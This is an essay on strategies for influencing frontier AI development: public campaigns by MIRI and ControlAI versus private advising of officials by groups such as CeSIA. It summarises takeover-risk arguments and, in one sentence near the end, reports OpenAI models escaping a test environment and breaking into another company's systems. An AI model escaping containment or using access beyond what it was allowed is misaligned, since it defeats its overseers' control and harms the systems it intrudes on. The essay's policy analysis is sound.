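# Public communication and private influence as strategies for shaping AI development

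## The two strategies and the people they try to move

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe have two broad ways of trying to change how companies build it. Public communication means openly informing the public, scientists or legislators about AI risk to change what companies build and how. Private influence means trying to change those decisions out of public view, through employment, advice or personal access. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the term AI existential safety for the effort to keep AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction.

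A researcher at an AI company who thinks that AI may kill everyone can resign and warn the public, or stay and write memos to the people who decide what to train next. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill us all by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI systems that seek power, instead joined the company. In an essay on the move, Carlsmith wrote that working there might be the best way for him to help, partly because he could help design the character and guiding principles of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thought the job was plausible enough to try, but he was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him.

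Private influence need not involve deceit. A researcher who argues with her manager in private hides nothing from the manager. Private influence becomes covert when the person conceals their real aim or backing from the listener or the public. For example, an adviser might help a minister with data protection without mentioning that a campaign to halt AI pays the adviser's salary.

Guarded speech is the separate practice of saying less than one believes about AI risk, or stressing milder concerns, to stay acceptable to the listener. Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers of it, writing that they choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. But people who speak mildly may also mean what they say. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes two camps. Incrementalists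 want to maintain good relations with industry, universities and government, while Yudkowsky and Soares's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI research to stop and says so bluntly. On the reviewer's account, both camps are sincere, and each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Wording alone therefore can't reveal guarded speech, and the evidence has to come from comparing what the same person says in different settings.

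### Three distinctions that can come apart

People discussing strategy often speak of an "inside game" and an "outside game", terms that combine three separate distinctions. An insider works in, or has trusted access to, a company or government body, while an outsider applies pressure from outside it through the press, campaigns, protest or open briefings. Work can also be visible or invisible to the public, and speech can be candid or guarded. The most familiar combinations are the outsider who campaigns visibly and candidly and the insider who works invisibly and speaks guardedly, but all the others exist too, or easily could.

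Evan Hubinger is an insider who spoke candidly in public. At Anthropic, he leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In a reply to Coxon, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The executives Coxon complains about are also insiders, but they are guarded when they talk to reporters and candid when they talk privately to colleagues.

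Outsiders vary as much. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) recounts how the backers of a proposed national ban on new datacentres asked his opinion of it. He told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacentre in another country. They later added a provision on chip exports, and he thinks it plausible that his words had some effect. His advice was candid, and he gave it outside any campaign. A guarded outsider might meet privately with a legislator's staff and talk only about fraud and children's safety, even though extinction worries her most. A campaign group that buys advertisements about job losses because it fears extinction is also guarded, but it works in public.

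The separation matters because people often treat an argument for one choice as an argument for another. For example, if officials listen better in private, it doesn't follow that anyone should tell them less.

### Who can change AI development, and how a message reaches them

Six groups can alter what companies build. They control different things, and the two strategies reach them by different roads.

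| Who | What they can decide | Route for public communication | Route for private influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | What to train, when to release it, how much computing power goes to safety | Press coverage; pressure from staff, customers and governments | Memos, meetings, advice from people they trust |
| Company staff | What to work on, report or refuse; whether to stay | News, and public statements by colleagues | Conversation at work; hiring |
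| Executive officials | Orders, export controls, testing, enforcement | The news they read; their superiors' worry about voters | Briefings, help with drafting, jobs in the department |
| Legislators | Laws, budgets, inquiries | Constituents, polls, open hearings | Closed briefings, draft amendments |
| Voters | Who holds office | News, campaigns, protest | Almost none |
| Other scientists | What to research, whom to endorse, where to work | Papers, talks, open letters | Letters and personal appeals |

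The full public route has many steps. A warning has to reach people, and enough of them have to believe it and care about it more than about competing issues. Politicians then have to notice this concern, pass a measure that binds the companies, and make sure it is enforced. If any step fails, the companies remain free to carry on.

Two terms describe the middle of the chain. Salience is how much attention the public gives an issue relative to others, which is different from what the public thinks about it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% of the public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A minister can learn very little from that figure about how many of those people would change their vote over the issue. The Overton window is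 the range of views that people can state in politics without others dismissing them as extreme. A legislator who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if the subject is outside the window. Public communicators try to widen it, usually by saying things outside it, and risk being dismissed themselves. Private advisers more often look for measures that already fit within it.

Public communication can also reach people who shape AI development without going through voters. Engineers read the news, and a company cannot train a model without them. Officials read it too. Axios' editors wrote that members of Congress and staff of the relevant federal agencies, in particular, needed to know about the September warnings.

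The private strategy involves fewer people. Someone gains a post or trusted access, learns what decision is coming and who will make it, and persuades that person. That person must have the power to act, and the decision must remain in force after they leave. Transformer credits this approach with several gains. Safety researchers inside companies won significant computing power for alignment research, and advocates in government got transparency rules and adversarial testing into the EU's AI Act of 2024. Transformer also counts President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded. These examples show what insiders worked on and what followed, but they don't show that nothing similar would have happened without the insiders.

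A company leader can set research budgets but may not be able to stop AI development. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said developers continue anyway because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. If he is right, a chief executive learns nothing new from a memo about the danger. Yudkowsky goes further in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the company down, its owners would replace him, and that if the owners themselves gave up AI research, their researchers would go to other companies. This is a strong argument against trying to end the race by persuading one leader, but it applies much less to smaller aims that a leader can decide, such as a delayed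 release or a better test.

Some leaders have responded to the same predicament by making public appeals themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in early 2026 that AI progress was too fast and called for regulation to force the industry's leaders to slow down. Although Amodei runs Anthropic, he approaches government as an outsider, asking it to impose on all the competitors a slowdown that none of them will undertake alone.

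### From a technical project to a public argument

The disagreement is older than the companies. By 2003, the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable" and that AI did not need them. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

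Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, set out the reasoning for the other side in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to go along with them:

- Unanimous strategies fail catastrophically if a single person or small group defects.
- Majoritarian strategies need most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations, to behave in a particular way.
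- Local strategies need enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a specific task.

He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, he wrote, for people who have decades to work on them. He warned that history books focus on the movements that had an impact, not the far larger number that came to nothing. Raising a hundred million dollars for a local project was hard, but vastly easier than achieving global political change. Speeding up a desirable technology was therefore a local task, and slowing a dangerous one was a difficult majoritarian task. Halting one altogether tended to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

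For AI, the choice of strategy depended on how much damage one exception could do. If a rogue system could cause only limited harm, rules that most developers obey would be enough. Yudkowsky expected that a machine past some threshold would improve itself so quickly that it could wipe out humanity or, if its makers had built it well, prevent any later machine from doing so. The outcome would then depend on the first such machine, so the task was to make sure that it was safe. This is a local strategy, though an extremely hard one, and it leaves the general public with almost nothing to do. He would not argue for restricting supercomputers, a proposal he expected the whole AI community to fight.

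For years, most people who worried about AI worked in technical research, at AI companies, or in government departments and think tanks. Social Change Lab, a research group quoted in Transformer, described most advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". *The problem of graceful deference* tentatively suggests one explanation, that people deferred too much to Yudkowsky and so put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). A simpler explanation is that public advocacy was hardly an option. Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a politician who talked about AI causing human extinction could expect ridicule.

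In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. The article came up at a White House press briefing. In May hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

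Yudkowsky now proposes a worldwide ban, which his 2008 scheme classed as impossible, and MIRI has turned from technical research towards persuading the public and governments. Two of his assumptions have changed. In 2008 he wrote that the raw materials for AI were already in every wristwatch and dishwasher, so that only missing knowledge kept people from danger. His later plan relies on the largest models needing hugely expensive specialised chips, which governments could gather into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He also no longer assumes that every country would have to consent, because the signatories would be ready to destroy an unsupervised datacentre with conventional weapons. The great powers would still have to sign, and getting them to do so is a majoritarian task on the largest scale, with much less time than the decades he once thought such tasks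 required.

The choice between public communication and private influence turns on six questions:

- Who holds the power to change AI development: a few company leaders and officials, or the voters and legislators who could bind them?
- Do listeners believe a plain statement of extreme danger, or do they stop trusting the person who makes it?
- Does public attention change decisions, or only what people tell pollsters?
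- Does publicity backfire, by provoking organised opposition, splitting opinion along party lines or drawing new competitors into the race?
- Do insiders keep their independence once a company or ministry gives them a salary, colleagues and access?
- How much time is left, and which of the two strategies could produce results within it?

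## The case for telling the public and scientists plainly

### Why MIRI turned from research to persuasion

MIRI took up public communication after its own research had disappointing results. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such AI safe. It started a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

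In a strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI explained that it was turning to policy work because its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and because non-specialists had proved more willing to listen than they had expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. That year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. MIRI still judged that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

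MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI still wants people to build superintelligence once they know how to do it safely. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that would let leaders halt development if they later decided to. The strategy is mainly for policymakers and their staff, but also for their trusted advisers, especially those with a national security background, and for the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. MIRI also keeps talking to technical experts, partly because they are best able to find mistakes in its arguments.

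Several people advised MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and save their credibility. MIRI declined, saying that many other organisations already took that approach and that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. It also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Its main reason was how much it was asking politicians to do. A legislator who hears that AI helps fraudsters has a reason to regulate fraud, but no reason to stop companies in every country from training larger models. MIRI thinks politicians will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their own children's.

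Like Yudkowsky's 2008 scheme, this argument depends on how much damage one exception could do. Unlike a partial limit on air pollution, which prevents some deaths, a partial limit on superintelligence may save nobody unless people use the extra time well. MIRI accepts that some officials will discount what its staff say or stop inviting them, but expects a reputation for speaking plainly to be worth more in the end. Soares also thinks people take the danger more seriously when the speaker isn't embarrassed to talk about it.

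The strategy included a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an online reference for the details it left out. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand, so they can neither choose nor check what a system will end up wanting. They argue that a superintelligence with goals its developers didn't intend would have the ability and a reason to take the resources people need to live.

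Readers of the 2024 strategy were already arguing about the phrase that became the title. In the discussion under MIRI's post, an employee speaking personally pointed out that the claim requires only that companies build superintelligence before they solve alignment, not that alignment be especially hard. Another participant replied that an AI with alien goals might still keep some people alive, perhaps because doing so would take few of its resources. Even if such an AI took over completely, this person saw only a 25–50% chance that "we all die" would be a good description of what followed. Some people who share MIRI's fear therefore think the phrase claims too much.

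The change of direction also put MIRI's income at risk, since donors who had funded its mathematical research might not support a public campaign. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years.

### Pressure from outside

Holly Elmore, who campaigns in the United States for an indefinite global pause on frontier AI, made a broader case for advocacy in 2023. She argued that people who feared AI had mostly kept working quietly even after ChatGPT made the subject respectable, so a new campaigner could add more than another adviser could. Campaigning also needs different skills, so it could bring in people who would never have worked on alignment.

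Elmore drew on her experience in animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with food companies while others picket them or film inside their farms. The companies agree to the negotiators' requests partly because dealing with the other groups would be worse. She expected something similar with AI. Outside evaluators usually need a company's permission to test its models and report what they find, but if the public were angry enough, the company might ask for the test itself.

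She also thought that insiders confuse the public. Most people find it odd that someone would help build a technology in order to protect them from it, and may conclude that the warnings are insincere. "Pause AI" avoids this problem and puts the burden of proof on the companies, which would have to show that a system is safe before building it. Campaigners can't control what legislators make of a slogan, and she argued that a garbled pause would still slow development, while a garbled attempt to "align AI" might fund more capable systems. She acknowledged that a divisive politician could adopt the slogan and turn half the country against it, and that training methods might keep improving during a pause, so that the first large training run afterwards produced a sudden and dangerous jump in ability.

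A related argument is that more research can't solve the central problem because it is political. A company that releases a model early collects the revenue and prestige, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. A research paper that proves the danger doesn't change those incentives or the race between companies, but a law that applies to every company can. Hunt (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, recalls that Demis Hassabis told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. A treaty might meet that condition, but more evidence of danger would not.

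People who reason this way want more of the movement's staff and money to go to advocacy, often for fairly modest rules such as outside audits, compulsory insurance or legal protection for employees who report dangers. They think people can support such rules without knowing whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2047. This argument is persuasive for audits, which would be useful on almost any timeline, but less so for a ban, because legislators would need technical work to define what they were banning.

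### Scientists as an audience

Few legislators or voters can judge an argument about how a neural network will behave in situations unlike its training, but they can find out who believes it. The extinction statement of May 2023 made that easy, with signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MIRI thought the statement and public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, had shifted opinion inside and outside machine learning.

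The single-sentence statement could attract so many names because it gave no probability, no date and no policy beyond making the risk a priority. Someone who put the risk at 1% and wanted more research could sign alongside someone who put it at 95% and wanted a ban. The statement is therefore good evidence that serious people worry about extinction, but very little evidence of what they think governments should do.

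The International AI Safety Report provides the detail that one sentence could not. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio chairs the large international group of experts who write it. The report reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It also sets out disagreements among researchers, including over how likely people are to lose control of AI. It does not recommend particular policies, so a minister can cite it without joining a campaign. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, cited it in his article, alongside warnings from the head of MI5, Dario Amodei and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He proposed an international moratorium, which the report does not recommend.

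Agreement among scientists could also change the norms of research. A doctoral student can choose a safety topic more easily if supervisors and reviewers respect it, and an engineer is more likely to question a project if colleagues share the concern. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, recorded a dissent along these lines in the 2024 update. She thought government scientists, regulators and company decision-makers needed stronger technical evidence. She expected more from influencing companies and building an academic consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, Britain still has no law requiring safety tests of frontier models, so her doubt about quick regulation looks right there, though this doesn't show that the research she preferred would have achieved more.

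An organization that wants to be candid can state its own beliefs or report what experts as a group believe. A critic in the discussion under MIRI's strategy wanted it to say that expert estimates run from about 1% to 99%. He thought this would be alarming enough, and more believable than near-certainty from Yudkowsky and people he had recruited. The MIRI employee answered that the institute had never claimed to speak for science, and that its leaders would be dishonest if they claimed to be unsure. A legislator deciding whether to take the subject seriously probably learns more from the range of opinion, but also needs to know why some people's estimates are so high.

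### ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tested speaking plainly to politicians more systematically than anyone else. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, staff draft specific policies, then approach everyone involved in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists. They tell them about the risk of extinction and ask them to take a public position.

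lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, describes the steps in Britain. Staff write to a lawmaker with whom they have no previous connection and ask for a meeting, in person or online. They explain the extinction risk and ask the lawmaker to sign a short statement. They then encourage those who sign to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. Only about three employees did this work directly. The figures come from ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to an allied group that includes some of its staff.

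The text that lawmakers sign is milder than the briefing and doesn't use the word "ban". In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, lawmakers note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, a phrase from the 2023 statement. They add that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A cautious MP can justify signing by citing what experts have said and what the government has already promised, so the earlier effort to get scientists to speak made ControlAI's job much easier.

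By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of outreach, 125 politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. Roughly 7% of MPs had signed. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the people who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce only about 80 signatures, so several dozen signatories probably needed no persuasion in a meeting. The politicians who agreed to meet were also likely to be more interested than the rest, so the conversion rate, though impressive, cannot be applied to Parliament as a whole.

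ControlAI (2026) reports that its staff often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence and who left the meeting as supporters. According to lgonza, US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign. Nobody appears to have tested what the British politicians knew beforehand or how much they remembered six months later. A signature also doesn't show how highly someone ranks the issue.

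Parliament has discussed superintelligence more since the campaign began. Lord Fairfax opened a debate on 8 January by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026), and Lord Hunt secured another debate that month. In March a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, would let a minister order the shutdown of a datacentre or AI model in an emergency, a national version of MIRI's off-switch. The government has since rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

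In September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), and it defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities in charge. An inspector can't observe that ability in a system that nobody has built yet, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to one. Deciding what counts as a precursor is the sort of technical question that Thiergart wanted researchers to answer.

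More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and according to Mondaq's commentary, this one was unlikely to go much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. Ben Lake, another of ControlAI's signatories, was due to lead a debate on 19 November, which Davies (2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*) describes as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber.

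Eleven days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's year leading the G20 to seek an international "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. These are aims for a negotiation, so they don't yet bind any company, and they don't include a ban.

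It is hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed to this. Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and recent conversations with the heads of AI companies, and his office's announcement doesn't mention the campaign. Events had also given him reasons to act. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham also said attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He might have made the same speech without ControlAI. The campaign's clearest achievement is in Parliament, where dozens of members had already taken a position and had a draft law to point to when the news made the subject urgent.

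### Extinction or nearer harms

People who favour public communication disagree about which danger to talk about first. MIRI and ControlAI lead with extinction because they fear it most and it alone seems to justify what they ask for. Others would start with harms that people can already see, such as chatbots that harm children, lost jobs, or datacentres that raise electricity bills. Of the AI harms tested in a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, extinction did the least to make British adults willing to act. Participation in campaigns also suggests that visible harms motivate more people. PauseAI's largest protest up to then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a datacentre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference because signing a petition is much easier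 than travelling to a march, but residents can also see exactly what they would achieve by stopping a local datacentre.

Those who favor campaigning on nearer harms also argue that a narrow law can later be expanded. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell, who had viewed self-harm content on Instagram, helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023. That law gave a regulator broad powers over online platforms, and ministers have since added to them. A regulator created to protect children from chatbots might later gain the staff and authority to inspect frontier models.

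It might also give ministers an excuse to stop there. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a 2026 exchange in which an MP cited warnings of existential risk and asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments. The minister began with existing rules on AI at the point of use and new powers over unregulated chatbots. Neither would stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Concern about chatbots had led to a law, which concern about extinction has not, but the minister could then cite that law when asked about extinction.

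Part of the disagreement is about audience. ControlAI's staff can spend a whole meeting explaining the risk of extinction to one politician and answering questions, then offer the politician something specific to sign. A stranger who sees a poster gets no such explanation and has no obvious next step. The evidence so far fits talking about extinction in briefings and nearer harms in mass campaigns, provided campaigners also tell the public about the danger that worries them most. Concealing it would be guarded speech, and supporters who joined over electricity bills might feel cheated when they found out. Elmore's proposed pause avoids some of this difficulty because it would address both job losses and extinction, so nobody has to pretend to care about only one.

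### Does the public have enough power?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that public opinion has little effect on AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the preferences of average Americans had almost no independent effect on federal policy once they accounted for those of wealthy people and organised interests. The AI industry also has plenty of access to ministers. lgonza counts more than 530 meetings it held with them on AI policy in Britain while ControlAI was briefing backbenchers. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

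Advocates reply that lobbyists do best when nobody else is paying attention. A minister can quietly drop a reporting rule that no voter has heard of, but will hesitate if the government could lose seats over it. Local opponents of datacentres have shown that ordinary people can block something AI companies need without persuading a national government. So the public's influence depends heavily on how much attention an issue gets, and public communication is one of the few ways to increase that attention.

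ControlAI's results give this reply only limited support. British subscribers to its mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with about five to ten signatures. The three employees who held meetings achieved far more. Plain speech to legislators can evidently win supporters without a mass movement, but those supporters have not yet got the government to legislate. lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and found that it recruited politicians unusually quickly. The two that changed the law or the constitution, one for the Climate Change Act of 2008 and one for a referendum on EU membership, also had broad popular backing. Briefings can get a bill introduced in Parliament, but a reluctant government probably needs public pressure to pass it.

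### Do broad demands crowd out modest ones?

Another objection is that campaigners who demand a ban use up time, money and goodwill that could have gone to a measure with a real chance of passing. They may also make testing or incident reporting look like the first step towards a ban, so that companies fight those measures harder. Elmore argued the opposite, that a licensing scheme looks like the moderate choice if a pause is part of the debate.

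There is little sign that the ban has crowded out milder ideas in Britain. Sobel, who introduced the ban, also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee proposed a regulator with legal powers and lighter rules for low-risk systems. In its own statement, ControlAI asks only for binding regulation. Burnham rejected the ban but later proposed independent checks and incident reporting. These milder ideas were able to advance alongside the ban, though this doesn't prove that the ban helped them.

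The objection is stronger in the United States, where legislators have put broad and modest measures into the same bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the two bills in September 2026, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports, and both remain in committee. Both bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence. The House version would also halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department had a full staff and had issued safety rules. A member of Congress who wants the department but opposes the halt can't vote for one without the other unless somebody splits the bill. Sponsors could reduce that problem by also introducing the department, or a testing requirement, as a separate measure. They would give up little by doing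 so, and they could do it without softening their case for the ban.

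## The case for advising governments in private

Governments settle many questions about AI without passing a law. Officials decide which dangers an international declaration mentions, what a safety institute tests and who sits on an expert panel. The public rarely learns who advised them. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues that people worried about AI neglect the work of advising officials because so little of it is visible. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which aims to reduce AI risks by teaching people about them and possible solutions. By his account, 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible and consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

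Charbel-Raphael also campaigns in public, and started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. He came to policy from technical research and at first found private advising "alien and slightly distasteful". He thinks both kinds of work should exist, but that private work gets too little attention. He guesses that perhaps 90% of the policy work inside administrations is out of sight, while podcasts about AI safety mostly feature researchers, and donors may underfund work they can't see.

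### Three ways of meeting an official

In the bluntest approach, which Charbel-Raphael calls the bazooka, a visitor delivers a prepared briefing regardless of what the official needs that day. A useful assistant listens first to learn what the official is working on this month, then helps with it, perhaps by sending a short note or introducing a useful contact. A trusted adviser is someone the official calls for an opinion.

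He thinks useful assistants often become trusted advisers. An official can't readily judge a stranger's claim that AI may escape human control, but can judge whether last month's note on a more routine subject was accurate and arrived in time. When a question close to the adviser's real concern comes up weeks or months later, the official calls, and the adviser can explain the danger to someone who already has a reason to listen.

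In many notes, the assistant reassures an official that a step is politically safe, for instance because another government document already uses the same wording. The assistant can also suggest measures that nobody in the office has considered, provided they fall within the Overton window. In CeSIA's case, this influence isn't covert, because the organization's subject is in its name.

The bazooka suits a parliament better than a ministry. ControlAI can brief hundreds of British lawmakers, so a bad meeting with one of them does it little harm. In an executive where three or four people handle AI and all know one another, a bad meeting with one may end access to them all. Charbel-Raphael finds that newcomers with technical backgrounds tend to use the bazooka anyway, because they think there is no time for anything else. Their concern is reasonable, since months spent on an official's other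 problems use up much of the time left if dangerous systems are a year or two away, and the official may change jobs before the right question comes up.

Advisers can also get a blunt message to officials by hosting a speaker who delivers it. The speaker has no relationship with the officials to protect and so can be candid, while the host stays on good terms with them. Charbel-Raphael praises AI Safety Connect, which holds large events alongside the international AI summits. Policymakers there have heard the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, and Charbel-Raphael writes that some were shaken. CeSIA does similar work. Its newsletter issue *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* describes a workshop on unacceptable AI risks that CeSIA helped organise beside the 2026 summit in India.

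### Why a few officials may matter more than a parliament

CeSIA focuses on the executive rather than parliament because of how France is governed. The EU's AI Act already contains the main legislation, so the French parliament has less left to decide. The president is directly elected and appoints a prime minister who usually isn't a member of parliament. Charbel-Raphael says the president's office sets the country's long-term direction on AI, including what an international summit in France will be about. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does, whether France supports changes to the AI Act, and what France puts on the agenda when it leads the G7. He would rather spend his time on the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade a whole parliament. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would put a third of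 them on a campaign like ControlAI's, since French MPs can still sign open letters, ask questions in committee and give ministers political cover.

Two meetings in Paris show how much depends on the French presidency. The international AI summits began in Britain in 2023 as meetings on safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the February 2025 summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI and to promote French technology, according to Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. The summit's final statement dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety. On 9 November 2026, Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said they all committed to better independent assessment of the most advanced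 models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the presidency gave no timetable or penalties.

The same president gave safety a minor place at one meeting and made it the subject of another 21 months later, and parliament didn't set the agenda for either. This supports Charbel-Raphael's view of where power lies in France, but it also shows the risk of relying on so few people, who had other priorities in 2025. Companies can reach them too, so a small non-profit has to compete for their attention with people who can offer investment. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that when France hosted the G7 in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders.

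In Britain the prime minister comes from the House of Commons and needs its support. Party manifestos shape policy, backbench MPs can force a government to act, and an MP whom ControlAI briefs this year may be a minister next year. Parliament is therefore a sensible place to start. But the executive still makes most of the decisions, as the government's rejection of ControlAI's bill showed. Britain differs from France mainly in how outsiders can put pressure on the executive, because British MPs have more ways to do so than French ones.

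Ministers and officials run the G7, most of the United Nations' work on AI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, so there is no parliament to brief. The EU does have a parliament, and Charbel-Raphael acknowledges that it was decisive in passing the AI Act and its rules for general-purpose models. But the European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act, and its force will depend on whether a commissioner is willing to fine foreign companies during a geopolitical crisis. Charbel-Raphael adds that the Act doesn't cover military uses or models that a company uses only internally, so any limits on those will have to come from executive decisions.

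He is more cautious about the United States, where he has no experience. His only American example is Scott Wiener, the legislator who got SB 53, a frontier AI safety law, through California's legislature. That example suggests a well-placed legislator can matter as much as a well-placed official.

### What private advisers can show for their work

The essay begins with a long list of decisions that Charbel-Raphael credits to people working out of sight. Someone persuaded the AI Office to involve civil society in drafting its code of practice for AI companies, when it had planned to include only industry. Someone negotiated the 2024 Seoul commitments, which led most of the leading companies to publish safety frameworks. In many cases he doesn't know who was responsible, and he later added that CeSIA was absent from the vast majority of those discussions. The list is good evidence that people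 make important decisions in private, but much weaker evidence that advisers who worry about catastrophe brought those decisions about.

He makes narrower claims about CeSIA's own work. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was drafting a report on red lines for AI. The draft covered ways people should not use AI but had almost nothing on how AI systems should not behave, so it largely left out loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the group included.

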